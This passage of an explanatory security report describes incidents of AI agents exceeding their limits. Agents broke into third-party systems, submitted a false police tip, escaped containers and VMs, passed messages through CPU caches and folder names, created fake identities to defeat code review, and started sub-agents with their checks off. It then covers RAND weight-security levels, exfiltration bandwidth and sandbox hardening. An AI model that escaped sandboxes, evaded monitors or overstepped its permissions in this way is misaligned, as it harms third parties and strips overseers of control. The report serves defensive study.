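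The same model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Its job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In the tip, it wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page about the murder described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

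The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that they found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic contacted them.

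Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company will continue reviewing transcripts from web-enabled tests, internal use and training. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows so far, none of these cases involved customer data.

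Searching transcripts has limits that more searching will not remove. Anthropic published the results of its scan of 481 million transcripts 19 days before it discovered the police tip. The scan looked for incidents as severe as the break-ins, and it started by finding signs of internet access, which reveal little when the agent is supposed to be online. A transcript also records only the agent's side of the connection, so it can show that Claude pressed "submit", but only the police could establish where the tip went.

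### How much can outsiders infer from these cases?

The organisations whose models or tests were involved reported all of these cases themselves. Most of the cases also lack a usable count of comparable runs in which the same thing could have happened but didn't.

The available rates are not comparable. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, and Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 come to about one in 12. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, without saying how many actually had a connection, so the rate for a model that is online during a hacking test could be far higher than Anthropic's figure implies. In AISI's test, the connection was open by design. AISI also counted actions less serious than break-ins, and its agents influenced one another, so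 the 10 runs are not independent events.

Out-Law mentions that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. Outside evidence makes this hard to believe. Philadelphia police found the false tip in their website's records, and GitHub confirmed to AISI that the agents had violated its terms of service.

But such confirmation came only after the testers had made contact. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the break-ins either. Incidents like these may therefore stay hidden unless testers look for them, and a company that reports many cases may have searched harder than one that reports none.

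METR is now investigating Anthropic's four break-ins under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. This is much better access than METR had at OpenAI.

| Case | Intended access | Actual access | Who noticed | Delay to discovery | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
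| Anthropic, January run | No internet | Open internet | Anthropic, while preparing transcripts for METR | About seven months | Break-ins at third parties |
| Anthropic, three incidents disclosed in July | No internet | Open internet | Anthropic, in a review after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest | User data taken and records deleted; malicious package run on 15 systems; another company's application breached |
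| OpenAI's models at Irregular | No internet | Open internet | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | Not disclosed | Real website exploited and its credentials used |
| AISI, 25 to 28 July | Internet for downloading tools | Open internet | AISI's security team, from Tor traffic | Up to three days | Real people targeted; AISI found no resulting real-world harm |
| Anthropic, October report | Live websites, with limits on some actions | Live websites | Anthropic, in an internal review | 72 days for the police tip | False tip marked as spam; commands run on a university server; paid data read without payment |

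## How are model weights kept from being copied?

A company can't revoke a stolen copy of a model the way Hugging Face revoked credentials that OpenAI's agents had stolen. Training is estimated to have cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only chips to run the model and a description of its structure, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

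These figures come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) introduced its scale of five security levels. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights. Some are familiar, such as exploiting unpatched software or using stolen passwords. Others include finding a forgotten copy on a less secure server, shipping tampered equipment through a supplier, bribing an employee and breaking in with weapons. Some attacks are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer costs $180. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee, because strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another.

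The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, from amateurs to the most capable states. Experts estimated how likely a single operation by each class would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic protection. For bribery, they put the chance at no more than 20% for amateurs and opportunistic professionals, 60 to 80% for the class that includes criminal syndicates, and over 80% for a state's top-priority operations. For getting a spy hired, they gave the syndicates' class no more than a 20% chance and top-priority state operations over 80%. These figures are rounded opinions, not measured success rates, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers.

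Each security level should withstand the corresponding class of attacker, and includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and logs, basic encryption, login with a second factor |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, hardware login keys, outside penetration tests |
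| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An air-gapped network or special devices that can't release the weights, eight independent layers |

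A layer counts as independent only if it should hold after every other layer has failed. Stopping stronger attackers takes more layers because they are likely to have several software flaws ready to use that defenders don't know about. RAND defines SL4 as the level that should stop the kind of operation a leading state hacking group can run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 as the level for the handful of operations that a top state prioritizes.

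The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed proposals. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

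### Fewer copies, encrypted, with the keys somewhere else

The simplest defence is to have fewer copies. A model stored on a dozen servers is only as safe as the worst-protected one. Under RAND's SL2, a company keeps weights off laptops and either blocks stray copies or searches its network for them. At SL3, it keeps weights in only a few central locations, such as one each for training, research and production, and staff can't add another on their own. This makes it harder for an attacker to find a forgotten copy, but one who gets into an official location can still steal the weights. A commercial service also needs many working copies, because every group of servers that answers customers has to load the model.

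Encryption at rest means storing the weights in a scrambled form that can only be read with a secret key. It protects them from a thief who steals a disk from a data centre, and from a hacker who can read the storage system but can't get the key. An attacker who has taken over an account with permission to decrypt can still read the weights.

The key that decrypts the model weights needs as much protection as the weights file. A company can keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key internally and has no function for exporting it. A hacker who controls an ordinary server then can't copy the key and use it later to decrypt stolen files. But if that server is allowed to send decryption requests to the module, the hacker can send them too for as long as the break-in lasts.

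For SL5, RAND suggests putting the weights in a device of this sort, which would run the model and allow limited further training but have no way to output the weights. RAND drew on the precedent of the organisations that issue the internet's security certificates, which have long needed to guard their most important keys while still using them. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI. A large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, so many of these devices would have to work together quickly without creating a new way for the weights to get out.

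### Confidential computing

Encryption at rest stops protecting the weights when the model starts, because the chips have to decrypt them to use them in calculations. On an ordinary server, an administrator, or malware with an administrator's powers, can then read the weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the machine can't read. It can also produce a signed statement of the code loaded there, so the owner can check the code before sending the weights.

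Encrypting memory matters most to a developer that rents its computers, since a malicious administrator at the cloud company would see only encrypted data. But the protected area has to be set up to guard the weights. RAND wants it to resist physical attack, to generate the decryption key itself and keep it inside, and to run only code that someone has audited and signed. That code may output the model's answers, but not the weights or the key.

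The protection therefore depends on the approved code. If a flaw in that code lets a customer read its memory, the customer can copy the weights. An insider can also steal them by getting malicious code approved. The method offers little protection against someone who can physically attack the chip, unless the manufacturer has designed it to resist such attacks.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, RAND did not consider it ready for production, partly because the versions for AI chips lacked protection against physical attacks. That judgement is more than two years old, so it is a poor guide to what current chips can do.

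### Approval by two people

Under two-party authorisation, one employee requests access to the weights and another has to approve it. RAND recommends the same rule for changes to the code that protects the weights, because an employee who could change that code without approval could also remove the rule. It recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve any full copy of the weights, such as one made for a new data centre.

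This stops a lone dishonest employee or an outsider with one stolen account. It doesn't stop two employees who work together, or an attacker who controls two accounts, since the system can't tell who is using an account. The Mythos 5 agent that created fake identities in July to push its code into a public project was trying to defeat a review in much the same way. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that guards the weights takes effect, so an attacker can't push one through overnight while the accounts' real owners are asleep.

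The rule also must have no exceptions. RAND warns about emergency features that let a programmer force a change through, and about ways to edit the files directly.

### Using a model without seeing its files

Most people who use a model never need its weights, because they only send text and get text back. A researcher who trains a model further needs more access than that, but RAND describes an interface that allows this training without giving the researcher the weights. One function takes in numbers that represent the input and returns the results from the model's last layer. The other takes in the error at the last layer and returns the corresponding corrections at the input.

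Narrow interfaces are easy to get wrong. A function that returns a single weight can leak the whole model, because a program can call it a trillion times. Letting researchers choose their own formula for scoring the model's output is also dangerous, because they can choose formulas whose scores reveal the weights.

RAND offers two options for researchers who need to run arbitrary code on the weights. They can upload code freely to a secure server that returns very little output, or they can work in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave. Both options take extra time. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, so strict limits on access hinder research, including safety research.

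A well-built interface stops ordinary employees, and anyone who has stolen their accounts, from downloading the model weights, but an attacker who breaks into the server behind it can bypass it. The interface also can't prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model to imitate the first one's answers. This doesn't copy the weights, but the imitation may be a good enough substitute. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, as summarised in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), defines a successful distillation attack as one that involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in the imitating model's abilities.

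### How long does it take to send a terabyte?

The large size of a frontier model helps the defender. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit (one billion bits) per second takes about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second it takes about 9 days, and at 1 megabit per second about 93 days. By limiting outgoing traffic, an operator can therefore stretch a theft from hours to months, which leaves more time to detect it.

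But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, which halves the size in this example. Many large models are also built from parts called experts, only some of which are used for any given word, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities.

| What the thief takes | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 5% of the file's size per year |
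|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 93 days | 20 years |
| All weights, rounded to 4 bits | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of the rounded weights | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days | 2.5 years |

Because someone may find further savings, RAND advises setting limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than its file.

The last column uses RAND's example of an SL4 limit, which hardware must enforce on the combined traffic of all connections. For this model, the limit is about 12.7 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a telephone modem in the early 1990s. At SL3, RAND suggests an even lower limit, 1% of the file's size per year, but only for the server on which researchers run their own code.

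Bandwidth has to be added up across all connections, because a thief can copy the weights as fast through ten channels of 1 megabit per second as through one channel of 10. It also has to be added up across locations. If twenty data centres each hold a copy and each obeys the 5% limit, an attacker who has broken into all of them can take a different twentieth from each and have the whole model within a year.

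A worse problem is that the model has to send out its answers. English text takes roughly four bytes per token (a word or part of one), so a limit of 12.7 kilobits per second allows about 400 tokens per second, enough for eight customers receiving 50 tokens per second each. Compressing the text would allow several times more, but a popular service would still need a far higher limit. Serving 100,000 people at once at the same speed requires 160 megabits per second, enough to carry the whole terabyte of weights in 14 hours. An attacker who controlled the servers and hid pieces of the weights in 1% of this traffic would need about 58 days.

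This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Either view can be right, depending on where the limit is applied. A research cluster or backup store rarely needs to send out a terabyte, so a low limit there gives strong protection with little disruption. Servers that answer the public need a looser limit, so the operator depends more on checking what the traffic contains.

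Individual download allowances can quickly add up across accounts. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out one gigabyte a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One rogue researcher would need more than 40 years to remove the 4-bit version of the trillion-parameter model, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months, far exceeding RAND's suggested 1% limit for the same kind of server.

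Slowing a theft only helps if someone detects it before it finishes. OpenAI's July incident was not a theft of weights, but the decisive alert came after 54 days, long enough to send the 4-bit version at 1 megabit per second with a week to spare. At SL4, RAND has the company test its own defenses with software that runs next to the weights and keeps trying to contact the outside, so that staff learn of any gap. At SL3, it also suggests a canary, a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm if anyone opens it, although many of its experts doubt that canaries work.

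An output limit is one of the few measures that can still help after a hacker has taken over most of a company's systems. It has no effect on someone who walks out with a disk, and very little on distillation, which needs far less data than copying the weights. It also works poorly for small models. A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each is 15 gigabytes, which takes 33 hours to send at 1 megabit per second. RAND accepts that the approach may stop being workable if models that small become dangerous.

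### Employees, their agents and unfinished models

RAND's experts increasingly agreed that insiders are a concern, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's SL3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights behind an output limit, 50 to work with them directly in an isolated environment, and 20 to make copies. It requires extensive screening every six months for everyone with access. Colleagues can also help detect insider threats. A US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, cited by RAND, found that in almost 40% of cases somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

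Employees' access now extends to the agents that work for them, and screening an employee does not show what an unmonitored agent will do with that access. rud.is describes a case from Anthropic's August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring these agents and found out only because of the deletion. It has since added controls that it says would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. The case did not involve a known theft of weights.

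Unfinished models also need protection. A checkpoint saved late in training can be almost as capable as the finished model, and one saved before safety training may refuse very little. RAND's levels therefore cover training and research environments as well as the servers that customers use. Checkpoints are difficult to keep track of, and OpenAI overlooked one during its July shutdown.

The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should protect some internal models better than the ones they sell. These include versions without safeguards that staff use for testing, and models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Some of these may never go through the evaluations that would trigger stronger security. The commentary recommends keeping a full inventory of internal models, automatically identifying which need a closer look, and protecting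 the riskiest ones against at least the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop.

The inventory is a good idea because a company can't guard a file it has lost track of. The argument that internal models need extra protection because they lack safeguards is a little weaker, since a capable thief can retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards. A better reason is that internal models are often more capable than any model on sale.

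### What developers say they do, and what outsiders know

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and lists the security of model weights as a common element. However, these policies are promises and provide little evidence of what the companies have built.

When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls under a standard it calls ASL-3. They included two-party authorization for access to weights and binary allowlisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs. Anthropic also introduced what it called "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls. These limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. Anthropic expected to lower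 the limits over time until it would be very difficult to take a model out before being detected. The announcement gave no rate, so outsiders can't do the calculation above for Anthropic's systems.

To limit how fast data could leave its systems, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving and why. It says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, a benefit that did not depend on the rate it set.

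The August 2026 report lists ten controls, according to rud.is. Besides those from 2025, they include hardware login keys, limits on where cloud storage may be located, and a rule that privileged cloud users must prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version without saying which six. This is reasonable because a list of weaknesses helps attackers, but it means readers cannot judge how well more than half of the controls work.

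According to the same report, Anthropic does not claim to withstand sophisticated insiders or governments that use new chains of unknown flaws. The report also says that no other frontier developer can withstand these attackers. Anthropic is a much less authoritative source on its competitors' security than on its own.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, but offers no test or audit in support. It credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4 because Anthropic uses binary allowlisting, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic's bandwidth controls don't fully qualify, because they are enforced in the network and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

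Anthropic has admitted that it can't stop the attackers SL4 is meant to withstand, which is good evidence that it is below SL4. The evidence that it has reached SL3 is weaker. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders as well as syndicates, while ASL-3 covers only basic insider risk. SL3 also bars even authorized users from reading the weights directly outside an isolated environment, which two-party authorization alone doesn't prevent.

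A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic falls short of its own standard. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The objection has some force because cloud companies like these own computers that run Anthropic's models, so their staff may have physical access to the machines. However, the argument is about how hard the promise is to keep and isn't evidence that anyone has broken in. Confidential computing with real physical protection would address the objection most directly.

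Anthropic's policy has since become more ambitious. The third version recommends that the industry protect weights against insiders, including the chief executive, and names SL4, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's own August report shows that this level of protection is still far off.

Outsiders have been able to check very little of this. According to rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. That test did not cover weight security. An equally serious test of weight security would give an outside team employee credentials and the system's design, then have the team try to copy a model's weights out of it. RAND asks for a similar test at SL3.

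The contractor incident of April 2026 is also a weak test of weight security. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Nobody took any weights, but the contractors had no need to, because the key let them use the models without a copy.

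Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. The reasons rud.is lists from the August report include uneven security among the providers of new computing capacity, and stricter checks on customers, which make theft more attractive to people who want a model without safeguards. A company that improves its public filters may therefore also need to improve its weight security.

### Research insights are harder to contain

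A competitor can learn how to build a similar model without copying the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. The paper reports that better algorithms for language models halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, close to a threefold gain per year.

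A terabyte of weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but an important technique may fit in a sentence, so limiting bandwidth won't slow its theft. The technique is also spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who work with it, and an employee can accidentally reveal it at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors. The people they consulted thought threats through personnel were highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, whereas the experts on weight theft had given amateurs little chance of bribing anyone.

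*Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Neither leak required access to a model's weights.

The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalization, dividing information so that few people know all of it. The lower levels resemble good ordinary practice. The higher ones could involve shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These would interfere with daily work more than locking up a file does, because researchers make progress partly by talking to each other. A company may reasonably choose strong protection for its weights and weaker protection for its ideas. But stolen weights can reveal some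 of the techniques behind them.

### Published weights

All these measures depend on the developer still controlling every copy. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies. The developer can't withdraw the model, enforce limits on its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. Encrypting its own copy would achieve nothing, because an attacker could use the public one. Signatures on weight files still help users detect tampering, but they don't restrict copying.

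An accidental release is just as permanent. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

When one company publishes its model weights, it can also reduce what another gains by keeping its own secret. A post on rud.is complains that Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, while GLM 5.3, which the post considers equally capable, can be downloaded by anyone. The post gives no comparison to support this. If the models were equally capable, a thief would have little reason to steal Mythos 5 for its abilities, and guarding it would do much less for public safety.

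A developer that publishes a model may still have related versions to protect. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes models that companies train further on dangerous material, such as biological data, to find out what someone could do with a public release. Others could do the same training once the original is public, but with a stolen copy they wouldn't need to gather the data or train the model themselves.

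## How is an agent's code separated from the machine it runs on?

An operator deliberately runs an agent's untrusted code on its own machine and has to stop that code from taking over the rest of the machine. Controls on model weights, by contrast, keep people away from a file.

When a coding agent runs a program's tests, the agent software passes the command to the sandbox, where the kernel starts a new process (a running program). The process can do calculations by itself, but it needs the kernel to open a file, send data or start another program. Each request to the kernel is called a system call. The kernel can do anything on the machine, so a process that exploits a flaw in the kernel may be able to do anything too.

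On 1 July 2026, Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI gave a talk about ways to put a barrier between the process and the kernel. According to The Stack, a technology news site, he began with the option of having no barrier, where the command runs as an ordinary process on the host. This is the fastest option, but an agent can do damage without exploiting a flaw, because it can already read and change whatever its user account can.

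| Where the command runs | What it shares with other workloads | What a single flaw can expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host and every container on it | Very little |
| Container with gVisor | The host's kernel, through a narrower interface | gVisor itself, and then a chance to attack the host's kernel | Slower file and network use; some programs don't work |
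| MicroVM | The hypervisor, emulated devices and processor | One virtual machine if the flaw is in its own kernel; possibly the host if it is in the hypervisor | A kernel to start and memory to set aside for each sandbox |
| Dedicated machine | The network, storage and management systems | The whole machine, possibly for later jobs too | A computer for each job, and a slow reset |

### From a container to a separate machine

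Linux containers combine several kernel features. Namespaces restrict what a process can see, so when it lists files or running programs, it finds only those inside the container. Control groups limit memory and processor time. A filter called seccomp can block chosen system calls. The remaining calls go straight to the host's kernel, which lets code in a container run almost as fast as it would outside one but also makes a flaw in that kernel very serious.

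An agent can get around a container without attacking the kernel. ZME Science's *Chat GPT's new O1 model escaped its environment* describes a 2024 hacking test in which a bug kept the target from starting. OpenAI's o1 model scanned the network, found a misconfigured service that managed the host's containers, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the flag, the hidden text the test required it to find. OpenAI said its test systems had remained secure because they did not rely on the container or the virtual machine for security.

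gVisor, an open-source tool developed at Google, narrows the path to the kernel. When the tests try to open a file, the request goes first to gVisor, which does much of a kernel's work itself and makes fewer requests to the host's kernel. An attacker may have to compromise gVisor and then find another flaw to reach the host. The detour takes time on each system call. A program that mostly calculates hardly slows down, but one that opens thousands of small files can slow down a lot. gVisor also doesn't reproduce every feature of Linux, so some programs fail. It is easy to turn on, at least. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a tutorial on checking AI-written code in Google's cloud, selects it with one line of configuration.

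Bhardwaj considered microVMs clearly the best option. In a microVM, the tests send their system calls to a guest kernel that belongs to that sandbox alone, and the processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. The guest kernel reaches disks and networks through emulated devices, which are software running on the host. An agent that takes over the guest kernel still has to break through those devices or the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Bhardwaj said this makes escape much harder but not impossible.

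Each microVM needs its own memory and must start its own kernel, and its disk and network traffic takes a longer path. Bhardwaj argued that security should come before performance, since engineers can hide slowness with clever techniques but can't hide a breach. This is right for hostile code, but a company that runs thousands of short, simple tasks will notice the overhead.

MicroVMs also make monitoring harder. The host's kernel handles every system call from an ordinary container, so a monitor on the host can record them. In a microVM, the guest kernel handles most system calls, so a monitor on the host mainly records disk and network traffic. The operator can put a sensor inside the guest, but an agent that takes over the guest may be able to switch the sensor off.

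On a dedicated machine, no other workload shares the kernel, the hypervisor or the processor. This removes some channels that microVMs leave open, including the shared processor caches through which OpenAI's test agents later exchanged messages. The machine still needs a network connection to receive commands, and a management system to restart it. An agent with full control might also alter the firmware, the low-level software that starts the computer, and those changes can survive wiping the disk. The operator has to check the firmware as well as the disk before giving the machine another job.

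OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so giving each its own computer would have been impractical. An operator can instead reserve a group of machines for one risky evaluation and run each agent in a microVM on them. An agent that escapes its microVM then reaches a machine used only for that evaluation, while the company's ordinary work runs on other machines.

### Matching the sandbox to the test

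Not every job needs the strongest barrier. The UK AI Security Institute built its sandboxing toolkit partly because existing products were too rigid. Some, for instance, could run Python code securely but gave the agent no access to the internet or files. The toolkit adds three kinds of sandbox to Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models. One uses Docker Compose, which runs several containers together. Another uses Kubernetes, which can simulate more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The third uses Proxmox to create virtual machines for high-risk tests.

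Inspect runs outside every sandbox, so testers can change the sandbox without moving the model or rebuilding the whole test. An agent that takes over the sandbox also doesn't automatically take over the test.

In its guidance, UK AISI treats tools, host and network as separate decisions. A model that answers written chemistry questions needs no tools, and without them it can't run code. A model that looks things up may need web pages but no command line. A test of whether an agent can break out of a container needs a strong barrier around the host, but may not need internet access. UK AISI runs such escape tests, and wants the person responsible for the risk to agree on precautions with the technical lead in each case.

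AISI's own hacking test in July 2026 had strong host isolation, but its open internet connection still let agents reach real people.

### Hardening the sandbox

Every software barrier has to be kept up to date. When developers publish a fix for a kernel, anyone, including a capable agent, can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The host's kernel, the guest kernel, the hypervisor and the software that manages sandboxes therefore all need prompt updates. Updating a kernel usually requires a restart, which can interrupt an agent that has been working for days. An operator can avoid much of this disruption by starting new sandboxes on updated machines and retiring the old machines as their runs finish.

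An agent has less need to escape its sandbox if the sandbox contains useful credentials. Ambient credentials are those any program can pick up from its surroundings, such as a key file in a user's folder or a token in the program's settings. Many rented cloud machines also have a local service that gives the machine's credentials to programs that request them. The test script in *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces* requests these credentials from inside the sandbox, and the request should fail. An operator can run the same check before every job.

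The coding platform GitLab offers agents that run automated jobs called flows. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that the sandbox blocks access to the keys used for remote login and passes on only the settings the agent needs. But a project can also have a setup script, which runs outside the sandbox. GitLab warns that the access tokens of whoever started the flow are present while the script runs. A colleague who can edit the script can therefore run commands with the access of the person who started the flow, so changes to the script need careful review.

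Operators should also delete a sandbox after a single run, so that the next agent can't inherit stolen passwords or hidden programs. This is hard because researchers want to save their agents' work. Bhardwaj's talk covered long-running agents whose sandboxes OpenAI can save, restore and copy. If an agent has compromised a sandbox, every copy made from it afterward is compromised too. It is safer to start each new job from a clean image made before any agent's code ran, and to use a saved sandbox only to continue the job it came from.

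Agents in separate sandboxes can still communicate if they can write to the same place. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, agents put messages in the names of folders. Checking the contents of files would have missed these messages, so the whole service has to be read-only, and an agent's requests must not be able to create anything on it.

Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that agents did not need direct access to the package service. He proposed that an agent instead ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put the package in a read-only location. This removes the shared space that agents can write to, but an agent that discovers a missing package has to wait. If another agent handles the requests, its instructions need to be narrow, because the requests are themselves messages leaving the sandbox.

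### Refusing to start

GitLab's sandbox runs on Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, a program that has to be in the job's software image. The job also needs permission to create the namespaces that restrict the agent's view of the machine. If the program or the permission was missing, GitLab ran the agent anyway, without the sandbox's protection, and put a warning in the job's log.

The operator's rules about files and websites then no longer applied. The agent could reach any destination the underlying machine could, while the settings page still listed approved sites. GitLab says that a flow can run fine and still be unprotected. It documents this behaviour but doesn't describe an attack that used it. The problem is much like the mistake behind Anthropic's accidentally connected tests.

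GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail when the sandbox is unavailable, which engineers call failing closed. An administrator can apply it to a whole group of projects, and individual projects can't turn it off. Without the setting, the job gives a warning and runs anyway. GitLab allows this so that work can continue, which makes sense for a harmless formatting job. For an agent that handles untrusted code, a failed job is much better because somebody will notice the failure and fix the sandbox, while people rarely read the log of a job that succeeded.

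The setting checks only that a command with the right name is present, and a project with its own software image or setup script controls which program has that name. GitLab therefore says that the requirement can't guarantee isolation for those projects. It suggests a firewall on the underlying machine for jobs that may run without a sandbox, and that firewall keeps working whether the sandbox is missing or fake.

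GitLab made the opposite choice for another part of the same product. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent gets no tools if the service that decides which tools it may use has a persistent error. Administrators therefore need to check each control separately. The most direct check is to try a forbidden action from inside the sandbox before the agent starts, and to cancel the job if the action succeeds.

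### OpenAI's move to virtual machines

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, according to its incident report. SecurityWeek describes the rule more broadly, as applying to any workload that executes model-generated or untrusted code.

On Linux, the new design puts a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). The container limits the files and processes an agent can reach, so a task that needs one folder can have access to only that folder.

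OpenAI's old sandboxes also ran inside virtual machines, and in July two agents took control of the virtual machines they were running in. Putting a container inside a virtual machine is much more useful if the virtual machine holds only one run, because an agent that takes it over then finds no work from other runs there.

After an agent found another way to get online in September, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the strengthened system. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that these agents escaped from hardened virtual machines. The agents exploited flaws in several microVM projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. Campbell writes that OpenAI has disclosed and fixed the flaws. Other operators who use the affected software are also safer once they install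 the fixes.

These tests were designed to favor the attackers. The agents ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models and used hundreds of billions of tokens in total. They had the source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses, and they worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's research systems. The escapes therefore show that a determined agent can break out of a well-built virtual machine, but not how often an ordinary agent would.

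OpenAI also said that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes in full, does not rule out routes that were difficult to exploit or that the monitors would have caught. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that outside evaluators warned they have not verified all the fixes. The move to virtual machines still looks right, because an agent that breaks out of a container now faces another barrier. The evaluators' warning is a reason to add more barriers behind the virtual machine, which OpenAI has done by controlling the network both at the sandbox and across the wider cluster.

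### How much does a second layer help?

Suppose a sandbox fails in 1% of runs and the network block behind it also fails in 1%. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in one run in 10,000 (1% × 1%).

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both layers, such as a stolen administrator account that controls the sandboxes and the firewall. This shared cause occurs in 0.1% of runs. Each layer also fails by itself in 0.9% of runs, and these separate failures coincide in 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of runs. In total, both layers fail in about 0.11% of runs, or one run in 925. That is almost 11 times the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

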